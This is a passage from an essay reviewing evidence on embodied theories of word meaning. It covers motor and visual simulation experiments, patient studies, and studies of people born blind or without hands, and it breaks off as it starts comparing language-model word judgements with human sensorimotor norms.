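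The clusters may instead come from differences in recording length. Response times were measured from the start of each recording, and the recordings lasted from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds. Each person heard about 20 sentences in matching combinations and a different 20 in mismatching ones, and two random sets of 20 recordings could easily differ by 50 ms in average length. People whose matching sentences happened to be shorter would seem to show the effect, and people whose matching sentences were longer would seem to show the reverse. Morey and colleagues' main analysis accounted for differences between sentences and still found no effect.

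Even a reliable effect might have revealed little about how people understand sentences. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that many of the test sentences end in phrases like "to you" or "to Andy", which people hear just before they move. Those last words could prompt a movement toward or away from the body even if people don't simulate the whole event.

Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of this task, but not that embodied accounts of language have failed, because other methods also suggest that the motor system has a role. In one such method, people turn a knob while reading about unscrewing a jar. No one has yet tested those methods on this scale.

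*Embodied Effects in Verb Processing and Learning* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent meta-analysis of such studies, covering 37 studies with 12,357 participants. On average, matching a verb with bodily experience made a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.011 to 0.508, so the true average could be anywhere from close to zero to moderate. Huang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.005, but an interval this close to zero implies a value of about 0.04.

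The results by type of verb fit poorly with the embodiment thesis. The thesis gives most reason to expect an effect for concrete verbs such as "throw", but their average effect of 0.22 was not significantly different from zero. The average for abstract verbs such as "choose" was 0.32, which was significant. Huang and colleagues suggest that abstract verbs call for richer, metaphorical simulations. However, their test statistic for the difference between the two groups corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11, not the 0.026 they print, so the groups may not differ. Verbs strongly linked to movement also showed no larger effect than weakly linked ones. Verbs in phrases and sentences had a significant effect (0.35), but single verbs did not (0.19). This suggests that if people simulate actions, they do so when they have a scene to imagine, not every time they read a verb.

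### Matching a sentence to a picture

Experiments on vision have generally held up better. They began with a thought experiment by Barsalou. A pencil in a cup stands upright, while a pencil in a drawer lies flat. Someone who simulates the scene should represent the pencil's orientation, but an amodal symbol structure such as IN(PENCIL, CUP) leaves it out.

In a 2001 experiment by Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan, people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", then saw a picture and said whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. The nail in the picture was either horizontal, as the sentence implied, or vertical. The correct answer was yes in both cases, but people answered 44 ms faster when the nail's orientation matched the sentence. Zwaan and his colleagues found the same effect for shape in 2002. After reading that an eagle was in the sky, people recognised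 an eagle with its wings spread faster than one with its wings folded. Louise Connell later found the opposite for colour. After reading about a steak in a butcher's window, people recognised a brown steak faster than a red one.

Zwaan and Pecher (2012), in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, repeated each of the three experiments twice, online and with more people. The table shows how much faster people were when the picture matched, along with the size of the effect in standard deviations. A negative number means they were slower. The last row comes from a newer experiment on colour.

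| Feature and date | People | Time saved by a match | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, 2001 | 40 | 44 ms | 0.13 |
| Orientation, 2012 | 164 and 172 | 33 and 38 ms | 0.10 and 0.09 |
| Shape, 2002 | 42 | 64 ms | 0.31 |
| Shape, 2012 | 176 and 176 | 57 and 70 ms | 0.15 and 0.18 |
| Colour, 2005 and 2007 | 60 and 42 | −138 and −154 ms | −0.25 and −0.27 |
| Colour, 2012 | 152 and 152 | 157 and 85 ms | 0.24 and 0.17 |
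| Colour, 2024 | 300 | 106 ms | 0.36 |

Connell had interpreted her result as support for mental simulation, arguing that colour is a less stable property than shape. Zwaan and Pecher got the reverse result and also took it as support. If both outcomes count in favour of the theory, the direction of the effect can't test it. Friedrich and colleagues, who support grounded cognition, make a similar complaint about the whole field. They argue that its main theories are so elaborate, and researchers use terms so loosely, that it is hard to disprove any of the central claims.

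Orientation was always the weakest of the three effects. Researchers had found it in English and German but not in Dutch. One suggested reason was that the Dutch experiments didn't require people to remember the sentences, so they may have paid little attention. In *Investigating Object Orientation Effects Across 14 Languages*, Chen, Szabelska and colleagues registered a plan for a large international test with a memory check every few trials. They calculated that 620 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.1, but noted that the number of pictures also limits what such a study can detect.

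The study eventually covered 18 languages and nearly 4,000 people. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) reports no compelling evidence that a matching orientation helps. People's scores on a test of mentally rotating objects didn't predict who would show an effect either. In the preprint, Chen, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) had concluded that the results didn't support current theories of mental simulation. The published abstract omits that conclusion and refers instead to a discussion of the implications.

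The evidence for colour has become stronger. In the earlier experiments, people could have used a matching colour as a clue, because the right answer was nearly always yes when the colour in the picture fitted the sentence. Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, removed this clue by adding trials in which the colour matched but the object was wrong, such as a picture of a pink marshmallow after a sentence that implied pink paint. In a preregistered test, 300 native speakers were still 106 ms faster when the colour of the right object matched. They made errors on 4.3% of those trials, compared with 13.1% when it didn't match. Non-native speakers showed a similar advantage.

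Readers therefore call to mind colours and shapes that a sentence only implies. It is less clear whether they do so by re-running perception. Someone who reads that a leaf was on the ground may infer that it was brown because they know that fallen leaves usually are, and that stored fact could speed up recognition just as well as a faint image could. Zwaan and Pecher think that amodal theories can produce such inferences only in a cumbersome way. But people can make them, since anyone can say which way a pencil in a cup is pointing.

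The result for orientation makes the simulation account harder to defend. A picture of a nail has to show it at some angle, but someone can describe the nail as long and thin without giving an angle. If readers represent the shapes of things but not their orientation, their representations are in this respect more like descriptions. Barsalou could answer that simulations leave out whatever doesn't matter at the time. He has also suggested that the idea of a simulator might help explain why so many psychological effects fail to replicate. It might, but only if researchers can predict when an effect should appear.

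### Leg words and the leg area

The motor strip is a band of the brain's outer layer that controls movement. Different parts of the strip control different parts of the body. The area for the feet is near the top of the head, and the area for the tongue is low on the side. Because of this layout, the embodiment thesis can make a precise prediction about where activity should appear.

Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller (2004), in *Somatotopic representation of action words in human motor and premotor cortex*, tested whether people use the body to understand words. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Volunteers silently read words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". Each type of word activated a different area along the motor strip, next to or overlapping the area active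 when people moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

Hauk and colleagues expected this because, according to the principle of Hebbian learning, nerve cells that are often active together form stronger connections. A child often hears "kick" while kicking or watching someone kick, so the cells that recognise the word should become linked to those that control or perceive the action. This explanation fits the causal reading of the thesis, and it predicts the pattern in the scans whether or not the motor activity is part of the word's meaning.

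Later scans have been less consistent. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which action words did not activate the motor areas. They also cite work in which "kick" produced motor activity, "kick the ball" produced less, and the idiom "kick the bucket" produced none. The result for the idiom makes sense, since it has nothing to do with legs. The drop for "kick the ball" is more surprising, because the phrase describes a leg movement more fully than the verb alone. It is also the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found in their pooled data, where verbs had larger effects in phrases and sentences.

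### Whether motor activity produces understanding or follows it

In *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, Pulvermüller (2005) asks separately whether understanding an action word activates the motor system quickly and automatically, and whether understanding the word relies on that activity. The brain scans provide evidence only about the first question.

In 2008 the cognitive scientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued that a person could understand "kick" through an amodal concept, with activity then spreading from the concept to connected motor areas. Reading about someone biting into a lemon may make a reader's mouth water, but nobody thinks the watering is how the reader understood the sentence. The motor activity in the scans could likewise be a by-product. Mahon and Caramazza don't deny that the activity occurs, so more scans of the same kind wouldn't answer them.

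Three kinds of evidence might show whether motor activity helps people understand words: how early the activity occurs, what happens when an experimenter disturbs it, and what happens when disease or injury damages the brain areas that produce it.

fMRI is no use for timing, because blood flow takes seconds to change and people understand a word in a fraction of one. Researchers have therefore used magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields of active nerve cells. In one such study, Pulvermüller and his colleagues recorded activity toward the front of the brain within 200 ms of an action word, about when people start to access its meaning. But the method locates activity only roughly, so they couldn't tell whether it came from motor cortex or from areas nearby. And early activity isn't decisive anyway. Signals can travel between connected areas in a few hundredths of a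 second, so motor activity at 150 ms could already be a consequence of having recognised the word.

Disturbing the activity is a more direct test. In *Functional links between motor and language systems*, Pulvermuller, Hauk and colleagues (2005) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief current in the brain beneath it. They applied weak pulses over the arm or leg area of the left hemisphere while right-handed people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the hand area made people faster on arm words such as "pick" than on leg words such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area had the opposite effect, according to the summary of the study in *Action verbs and the primary motor cortex* (Tomasino et al., 2008).

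This shows that changes in motor areas can affect how people process words, which a scan can't show, but it doesn't refute the by-product account. Talking Brains (2008), a blog on the neuroscience of language, gives an alternative explanation. Suppose one group of cells, A, stores the concept of kicking, and another group in motor cortex, M, stores the movement. If the two are connected, stimulating M will partly activate A, and people will process the word faster. The experiment would then have the same result even if the meaning of "kick" were entirely in A. The task is another weakness, since people can often tell that "kick" is a word and "kilk" isn't without thinking about what "kick" means.

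If stimulation made people worse at judging meaning, the result would be harder to explain in this way. Neuroscience News' *Motor Cortex Contributes to Word Comprehension* describes an experiment with 28 volunteers that comes closer to the right design. The researchers stimulated primary motor cortex within 200 ms of a word's appearance, and compared a task that required understanding the word with one that required only recognising it as a word. They concluded that motor cortex plays a functional part in comprehension. This is probably the best kind of stimulation evidence for the thesis, but the connection between A and M runs both ways here too. A pulse that disrupts M may also disrupt A, briefly slowing the use of a concept stored entirely outside motor cortex. Ruling this out would require finding people who lost part of a word's meaning along with its motor representation.

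### Parkinson's disease, motor neurone disease and apraxia

For this purpose, researchers have most often studied Parkinson's disease. It destroys brain cells that produce dopamine and makes movement slow and difficult, so the embodiment thesis suggests that it should also cause particular trouble with words for actions. Many studies have found such trouble. For example, *Action naming is impaired in Parkinson disease patients* reports that patients were worse at naming pictures of actions than pictures of objects, while healthy older people and people with Alzheimer's disease showed no such difference.

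Medication also seems to matter. In *Sequential production of motor-action verb subtypes in Parkinson's disease patients*, 34 patients without dementia listed as many verbs as they could, both on and off levodopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. On the drug, they produced more verbs for specific movements, such as "sew" and "knit", than verbs such as "run" and "sleep".

But dopamine supports executive function as well as movement. Executive function covers the abilities people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold things in mind. *Predictive language comprehension in Parkinson’s disease* reviews evidence that impairment of these abilities explains the problem with verbs. In one study, the patients who had most difficulty producing verbs in sentences were also worse at switching tasks and at tests of working memory. Verbs may be harder than nouns for anyone with this kind of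 impairment, because using a verb means keeping track of who did what to whom. Kavé, Goral and colleagues (2025), in *Does Parkinson's disease affect verb production in picture descriptions?*, describe the causes as still in dispute and note that the deficit is clearer when patients retrieve single words than when they speak in connected sentences.

In *Flexibility of action verbs processing in Parkinson's disease* (2025), Giacobbe, Baiano and colleagues tested comprehension more directly by comparing 31 Parkinson's patients with 31 healthy people of about the same age. In one task people judged the meaning of verbs, and in the other they only looked for a letter in them. Patients were slower and less accurate on action verbs than on abstract verbs, but only when they had to judge meaning. Giacobbe and colleagues infer that people use the motor system when a task calls for it, not automatically.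 Fernandino and colleagues (2013) had concluded that the disease also disrupts automatic processing of action verbs.

The difference between action and abstract verbs favours a motor explanation, since poor executive function should affect both. But the stage of the disease and scores on a verbal fluency test predicted how slow patients were on both kinds of verb, as one would expect if much of the slowing were general.

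A cleaner test would compare verbs linked to different limbs. If the thesis is right, someone whose arms are worse affected than their legs should have more trouble with "pick" than with "kick", a difference that a general problem with attention or memory wouldn't cause. *Narrative analysis in individuals with Parkinson’s disease following intensive voice treatment* says that patients have most difficulty with verbs linked to their most impaired limbs, but it cites only one study for this. If other laboratories repeated that finding in a large group, it would be better evidence for the thesis than any of the reaction-time experiments.

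Evidence from motor neurone disease, which kills the nerve cells that drive the muscles, is similarly hard to interpret. In 2001 Bak and colleagues described patients with both the disease and dementia who had more trouble with verbs than with nouns. But their disease had also damaged Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe important for language in general, so the loss of motor cells may not have caused their trouble with verbs.

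Apraxia provides the strongest evidence against a full version of the constitutive reading. People with apraxia, often after a stroke, can no longer carry out familiar actions properly although their muscles still work. If understanding "hammer" consisted of re-running the motor program for hammering, someone who had lost the program would no longer understand the word. In *Action performance and action-word understanding* (2010), Papeo and colleagues reported double dissociations among patients with left-brain damage. Some performed actions badly but understood the words for them, while others showed the reverse. A defender of the thesis can say that the patients who understood the words had lost only the ability to execute the program, or that enough of the meaning survived elsewhere for them to pass the test. The second reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that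 the motor part is essential to understanding the word.

### Using both bodily and language-based knowledge

Results like these have led many researchers toward hybrid theories, some of which give a large role to what people learn from language itself.

The cognitive scientist Max Louwerse argues that much of the knowledge that seems to come from the body is also present in patterns of words. People judge "attic" and "basement" to be related more quickly when "attic" is above "basement" on the screen than when it is below. This could be because they simulate a house, but Louwerse points out that English speakers also tend to mention the higher thing first, so a reader who had learned only the usual word order would respond the same way. In 2010 he and Patrick Jeuniaux compared the two explanations. Word order predicted responses better when people judged whether written words were related,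 and the objects' real positions predicted them better when people judged the arrangement of pictures. Louwerse concludes that language gives people a quick, rough route to meaning, and that they simulate when a task requires more detail.

The philosopher Guy Dove goes further in the same direction. He thinks learning a language gives people both labels for concepts they have already acquired through experience and a further system for storing and combining information, which is especially useful for things they have never perceived. In a 2024 paper, he uses the success of language models as evidence of how much such a system can learn from ungrounded words. He still thinks human concepts also depend on the senses and the body.

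Barsalou's position is closer to this than his reputation might suggest. He describes thinking as the product of classic cognitive processes interacting with the senses, the body, and the physical and social environment. He objects to the idea of an isolated reasoning module, but his alternative leaves room for processes other than simulation.

Hybrid theories fit the mixed evidence well. They allow for motor effects that appear in some tasks but not others, and for patients who understand verbs for actions they can't perform. But they risk being able to explain any result, because researchers can attribute an effect to simulation and the absence of one to reliance on language. Louwerse's version is testable because he says in advance which tasks should favour which kind of knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues want the field to start again from two modest claims, that people represent concepts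 by reactivating earlier mental states and that they represent abstract concepts by mapping them onto concrete ones. They acknowledge that either claim could turn out to be false.

### What the experiments support about people

Casasanto's full form of the constitutive reading, in which a word's meaning consists entirely of simulation, looks wrong. It is hard to reconcile with evidence that some patients understand "hammer" but can't hammer, and that 1,278 people responded no faster on average when their hand moved in the direction the sentence described.

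The moderate form, where simulation makes up part of the meaning, is still possible. The evidence for it is stronger for sight than for movement, since the colour effect survived a preregistered test that removed the most obvious shortcut. But nobody has yet ruled out the by-product account, and the effects are small, which should limit what anyone concludes from them. A person who takes a tenth of a second longer to recognise a brown leaf after reading about a green one has still understood the sentence. Simulation may also contribute to a person's conception of a leaf rather than to the meaning of "leaf".

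Most of these experiments provide little evidence about the causal reading, because they test how adults use words they learned long ago. The partial exceptions are the training studies in Huang and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people learn verbs while gesturing or acting them out. Such training can help, but this doesn't show that learners need it, and many of the participants were learning a second language and already had the concepts. A much stronger test is whether people who never had the relevant experience, such as those born blind or without hands, end up with different meanings for the words.

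## People who lack a sense or a limb

People born blind have never seen red, but they grow up among people who use the word "red". Their blindness removes one bodily source of meaning and leaves language in place, which no experiment on sighted volunteers can do. On a strict causal reading of the embodiment thesis, people can acquire the meaning of "red" only by seeing it, so people born blind should never acquire it. If a visual representation is an essential part of the meaning, whatever they do acquire should differ from what sighted people mean by "red".

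The philosopher John Locke expected blind people to fail to understand color words. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes his reasoning that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that yellow is a texture. Caramazza, who proposed the by-product account with Mahon, takes nearly the opposite view. In the Harvard Gazette (2019), he compares how a blind person learns about red to how everyone learns about quarks or justice, through descriptions and hearing the words in use.

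A text-trained model also learns only second-hand, so these cases come up in arguments about AI. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, sensibly warns that this doesn't make blind people comparable to language models. Their cases are evidence about what understanding a visual word requires.

### A blind child's "look"

The classic study, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's *Language and Experience* (1985), followed a girl called Kelli, blind from birth, through her early childhood. She began to use "look", "see" and colour words at about the same age as sighted children. When the researchers told her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds turned their faces upward. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could now look, she ran her hands all over it.

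When "look" applied to Kelli, she took it to mean something like exploring with her hands. She knew it meant something else for other people, and would hold up an object for her mother to see. Landau and Gleitman wondered how she had worked this out. Her mother tended to say "look" when something was within Kelli's reach, but she also said "hold" and "give" in those situations. The grammar of her mother's sentences distinguished the verbs better, and Landau and Gleitman concluded that children use grammar as a clue to meaning. A learner with only text would also have that clue.

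An embodiment theorist can explain Kelli's use of "look", since she tied the word to a sense she had. Colour is a harder case for the thesis because it can't be heard or felt. By the age of four, Kelli knew that physical objects have colours and ideas don't, and that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. She also knew that her dog was golden and grass was green.

She was only one child, but later studies of adults found similar results. Blind and sighted adults make almost identical judgements about which visual words are similar, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, a 2025 paper on children born deaf or blind. Both groups understand that staring is long and intense while peeking is brief, and both distinguish a flash from a glow. Many blind adults also know that orange is closer to red than to blue, though their judgements vary more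 than sighted people's.

### Sorting animals by shape and colour

Kim and her co-authors wanted to know how blind people learn such things. They tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online. In the main task, people sorted 30 cards with animals' names, in Braille or print, into piles of animals with similar shapes. They did the same for skin texture and for colour.

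Blind people may be remembering what sighted people tell them. If so, they should do best on whatever is easiest to put into words. To measure how easily something is put into words, Kim and colleagues asked the sighted participants to describe their piles and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen descriptive words would match.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' piles | Chance that two descriptive words match |
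|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The guess was wrong. Sighted people found colour by far the easiest feature to describe, but the groups disagreed most about colour.

Kim and colleagues think blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. Blind participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half thought that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see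 easily, so inference gave a more accurate answer than sight.

Inference helps much less with colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. Another possible explanation is that sighted people don't often mention the colours of common animals, though Kim and colleagues know of no evidence for this. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that the language of sighted people doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. It would be unsurprising if speakers left these colours out, since people seldom tell each other what they assume everyone knows, and are more likely to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white.

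### Black polar bears

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two other researchers distinguished knowledge of particular colours from knowledge of how colour works. Their experiments, described in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. When asked for a common colour of bananas, nearly all the sighted participants said yellow, but only half the blind participants did.

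The groups agreed much more on whether two objects of the same kind would have the same colour. Both thought that two strawberries probably would, and so would two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. They thought two books might well differ. To rule out memorised facts, the researchers also described unfamiliar objects on an invented island, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power, and asked whether the next one would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers.

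Blind and sighted participants also gave similar kinds of explanation, even where they disagreed about the colour. In Trott's example, nearly all the sighted participants said that a polar bear's white fur hides it in the snow. Some of the blind participants thought polar bears were black, and explained that black absorbs heat in a cold place. Their explanation was a good one, although only the skin under the bear's white fur is black.

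Someone who reasons like this understands a great deal about colour. They lack some particular facts, which they can learn when somebody mentions them. Most blind people know, for instance, that American school buses are yellow. Of the four senses of understanding, competent use is largely intact, as is much of the organisation of their concepts. They lack the felt experience of red, as Mary does before she leaves her black-and-white room.

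Experience of colour may still improve some uses of colour words. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports a study in which colour-blind people understood colour metaphors about as well as people with full colour vision, but painters did better than others on unfamiliar metaphors. Most colour-blind people do see some colours, so studying them is a much weaker test than studying people born blind. The painters may also have spent more time talking about colour.

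### What blind people could learn from patterns of words

People born blind can't have learned by looking at embers and ice that red is hot and blue is cold. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) tested whether ordinary text contains these associations. It used ratings from an earlier study in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people placed nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe.

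They then placed the same words on the same scales using only word vectors computed from text. To get a scale from cold to hot, one subtracts the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot", and then measures how closely each colour word points in the resulting direction:

score(red) = cos(hot − cold, red)

In an invented example with two-number vectors, "hot" is (3, 1), "cold" is (1, 3), "red" is (2, 1) and "blue" is (1, 2). Subtracting "cold" from "hot" gives the scale (2, −2). "Red" scores 0.32 on it and "blue" scores −0.32, so red is the hotter colour on this scale.

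With vectors trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These vectors predicted the ratings better than vectors trained on a much larger collection of web pages, perhaps because novels often describe characters as blue with cold or green with envy. The result didn't depend only on obvious pairs like "green" and "unripe", since the figures were still 0.58 and 0.37 when the researchers allowed for those pairs.

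The text predicted sighted people better, which is odd because blind people rely on language more. One reason is that the blind participants differed more among themselves. Another may be that sighted people wrote most of the text, so it partly reflects what they see. *Embodied language of emotions*, a study of which parts of the body people associate with emotions, found the opposite pattern. It reports correlations with text statistics of 0.38 for people born blind and 0.29 for sighted people.

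Neither result proves that people learn these associations by tracking which words go together. In another experiment, van Paridon and colleagues tested 100 students and found that the associations of those who read more fiction were no closer to the patterns in fiction. The researchers suggest that the students may have been too alike for a difference to show.

The same three researchers returned to the subject in *Learning about color from language* (2025), with Liu as first author. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite it for the finding that modern language models name the colours of objects much as sighted people do. Smaller models sometimes don't, and their errors seem to come from how often a colour is mentioned. They may call a banana green, presumably because writers mention a banana's colour more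 when it is unusual. Blind people don't make this mistake in the same way.

If a large enough model can learn the usual colour of bananas from text, then language contains that information, and the fact that half the blind participants didn't give that colour doesn't show that knowing it requires sight. They may have missed it because a person hears only a tiny fraction of what such a model reads, and remembers even less. Sight seems to be an efficient source of this kind of knowledge, but not an indispensable one.

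Hauptman and colleagues also asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both blind and sighted people gave higher estimates for objects that colour makes more useful. One blind participant explained that colours in a fairy tale book "grab a kid's attention".

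GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of each group. On the differences within pairs, its estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Hauptman and colleagues treat the model as trained only on text, but its training included images, so the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate what text supplies. The model's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", which is a reason not to treat such explanations as reports of how it reached its answers.

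### Two codes for the colour of a rose

When sighted people recall the colour of a rose, areas of visual cortex that also process seen colours become active. Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, looked for knowledge of object colours in the brains of sighted people and of people blind from birth or soon after. They found it in the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, an area behind the temple, in both groups, but in visual cortex only in the sighted group. They conclude that people store such knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning.

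The scans support the moderate version of the constitutive reading fairly well. A sighted person's knowledge of roses does seem to include something visual, which is absent in blind people. But the scans also count against the view that this knowledge is entirely visual. Sighted people also have the non-visual code, and blind people manage with it alone, although they performed only partly like sighted people on the colour tasks.

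Blind people also don't seem to store words for purely visual things simply as abstract words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites work in which their brains responded differently to things they can't perceive, such as rainbows, than to abstractions such as freedom. The response to rainbows also differed from the response to rain, which they can feel. Even in sighted people, the visual code may depend on language. According to *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, a 2025 paper, it requires a connection with the language system.

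This evidence doesn't settle what the visual code does when a sighted person reads the word "rose". *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: simulation could be necessary for understanding, useful but not necessary, or neither. Studies of blind people can rule out the first, but they can't show which of the other two is true.

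### People born without hands

Patients with apraxia are an imperfect test of the simulation account because they once had the motor programs for familiar actions and may have kept some of them, whereas someone born without arms never had a program for throwing with an arm.

In 2013 Gilles Vannuscorps and two colleagues tested D.C., a man born without upper limbs. He recognised hand actions in videos, photographs and mimes as quickly and accurately as other people. He did worse only when films showed just points of light moving with the actor's body, and then only for hand actions. The researchers concluded that vision is normally enough to recognise hand actions, but that motor knowledge helps when there is very little to see.

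Vannuscorps and Caramazza followed this up in 2016 with eight experiments on people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these participants perceived, predicted, understood and remembered other people's arm movements as efficiently as people with typical arms. They also made the same small error, perceiving a moving arm as slightly ahead of its real position, but only if a real arm could comfortably have reached that position. Psychologists had taken this error as a sign that viewers were simulating the movement. In 2019 Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that people could also process the meanings of verbs for hand actions without motor representations of those actions.

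Some results do suggest that having hands helps with certain tasks. In another 2016 paper, Vannuscorps and Caramazza reported that people born without hands had poorer short-term memory for hand postures, and D.C. had trouble with points of light. But neither task requires knowing what "throw" means.

In 2017, Ella Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza scanned the brains of five people born without hands. In most people, part of the visual cortex responds both to pictures of hands and to pictures of tools. Four of the five had the same overlap, even though they had never used tools by hand. This weakens the assumption that the overlap must come from manual experience, but the study tested vision, so it bears only indirectly on how people understand words.

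The best reply for defenders of the embodiment thesis is that people born without hands can act on things with their feet, as the five in Striem-Amit's study did when they used tools. A person who picks up a cup with their toes has bodily experience of grasping, and may simulate it when they read "grasp". This is plausible, but it weakens the thesis considerably. If experience with any limb is enough, the meaning of "pick" doesn't depend on the activity that Hauk and colleagues found near the finger area of the motor strip. The thesis then claims only that people need some experience of acting on things, and nobody born without hands is a counterexample to that.

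### Helen Keller

In *The Story of My Life* (1903), the American writer Helen Keller describes how an illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. Until she was nearly seven, she communicated with signs of her own. To ask for bread, she mimed cutting slices and buttering them.

Anne Sullivan arrived to teach Keller in March 1887 and began spelling words into her hand. Keller soon learned to spell "pin", "hat" and "cup" back. By her own account, she was only imitating the finger movements and didn't know that words existed. About a month later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller writes that she suddenly understood that the word meant "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". A letter Sullivan wrote at the time describes the same event, so Keller's memory isn't the only evidence for it.

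Sullivan had put a doll in Keller's arms while spelling "doll", and Keller had felt the doll and the letters together for weeks without connecting them in the right way. At the pump, she grasped that things have names. Sensation was part of what made this possible, but it had not been enough. The episode therefore does not simply illustrate Harnad's argument that empty symbols acquire meaning through contact with the world, since Keller had been in contact with the world throughout.

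Once she had that idea, Keller learned a great deal through language, including words for things she could never touch. While Keller was concentrating on how to string some beads, Sullivan tapped her forehead and spelled "think", and Keller realised that the word named what was going on in her head. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she explains that she could conceive of scarlet and crimson as different because an orange and a grapefruit smell different.

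Some critics thought such passages were just words. In the 1930s the blind psychologist Thomas Cutsforth complained that educators taught blind children to use visual language that had no reality for them, and he used Keller's writing as an example. Critics could also point to a story she wrote at eleven, which turned out to be very close to a published one that someone had once read to her, and to her later admission that she couldn't always tell her own thoughts from what she had read. Cutsforth was right that the word "scarlet" gave her no experience of the colour, but she could still have had an idea of what the word was about, and the later research on colour suggests that she probably had quite a good one.

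Keller is also a less extreme case than people sometimes suppose. She could see and hear until she was 19 months old, by which age most children understand many words and say some. She recalls learning to say "water" before her illness and still making the sound "wah-wah" for it afterwards. She also had touch, smell and taste all her life, and could walk, eat and climb trees.

### The senses that remain

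These studies count against the claim that understanding "red" requires sight, or that understanding "throw" requires arms. They don't show that someone could understand either word with no senses at all, because every person studied has a body and several working senses.

People who lack one sense can also learn about objects through the others. Blind people can learn the shape of a cup by holding it, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* proposes that touch often makes up for missing sight. In a preregistered study from 2025, *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people were as likely as sighted people to produce a gesture for things one can handle, but produced fewer for animals and for objects one can't handle. The largest differences overall were for animals. A blind person can't learn a banana's colour by touch,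 but can still handle the object that the word "yellow" describes.

The brain also adapts to a missing sense. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language, which may explain why they seem to be better than sighted people at understanding difficult sentences. A blind person's brain therefore differs from a sighted person's in more than its lack of visual input, and it may have learned the same meanings in a way that most people's brains never do.

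Harnad can accept all these results, since he requires direct grounding for only some words. A blind person grounds thousands of words through touch, hearing, smell, taste and movement, and can learn "red" from other people. A text-trained model has to learn all its words that way.

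## Comparing word judgements by models and by people

Researchers can ask a text-trained model the kinds of question that psychologists have asked blind people, and compare its answers with those of people who have all their senses. Early results favoured the models; in 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported that language models could predict people's sensory judgements in six domains, including colour, pitch and taste. Later results are more mixed, partly because how closely a model agrees with people depends heavily on the question.

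### Ratings for each sense and each part of the body

Most of these studies use sensorimotor norms, which are averaged human ratings of how strongly each word is tied to each sense and each part of the body. The largest English set, the Lancaster norms of 2020, covers about 40,000 words. Its 3,500 participants rated words from 0 to 5 on six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is happening inside one's own body). They used the same scale for actions of the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso.

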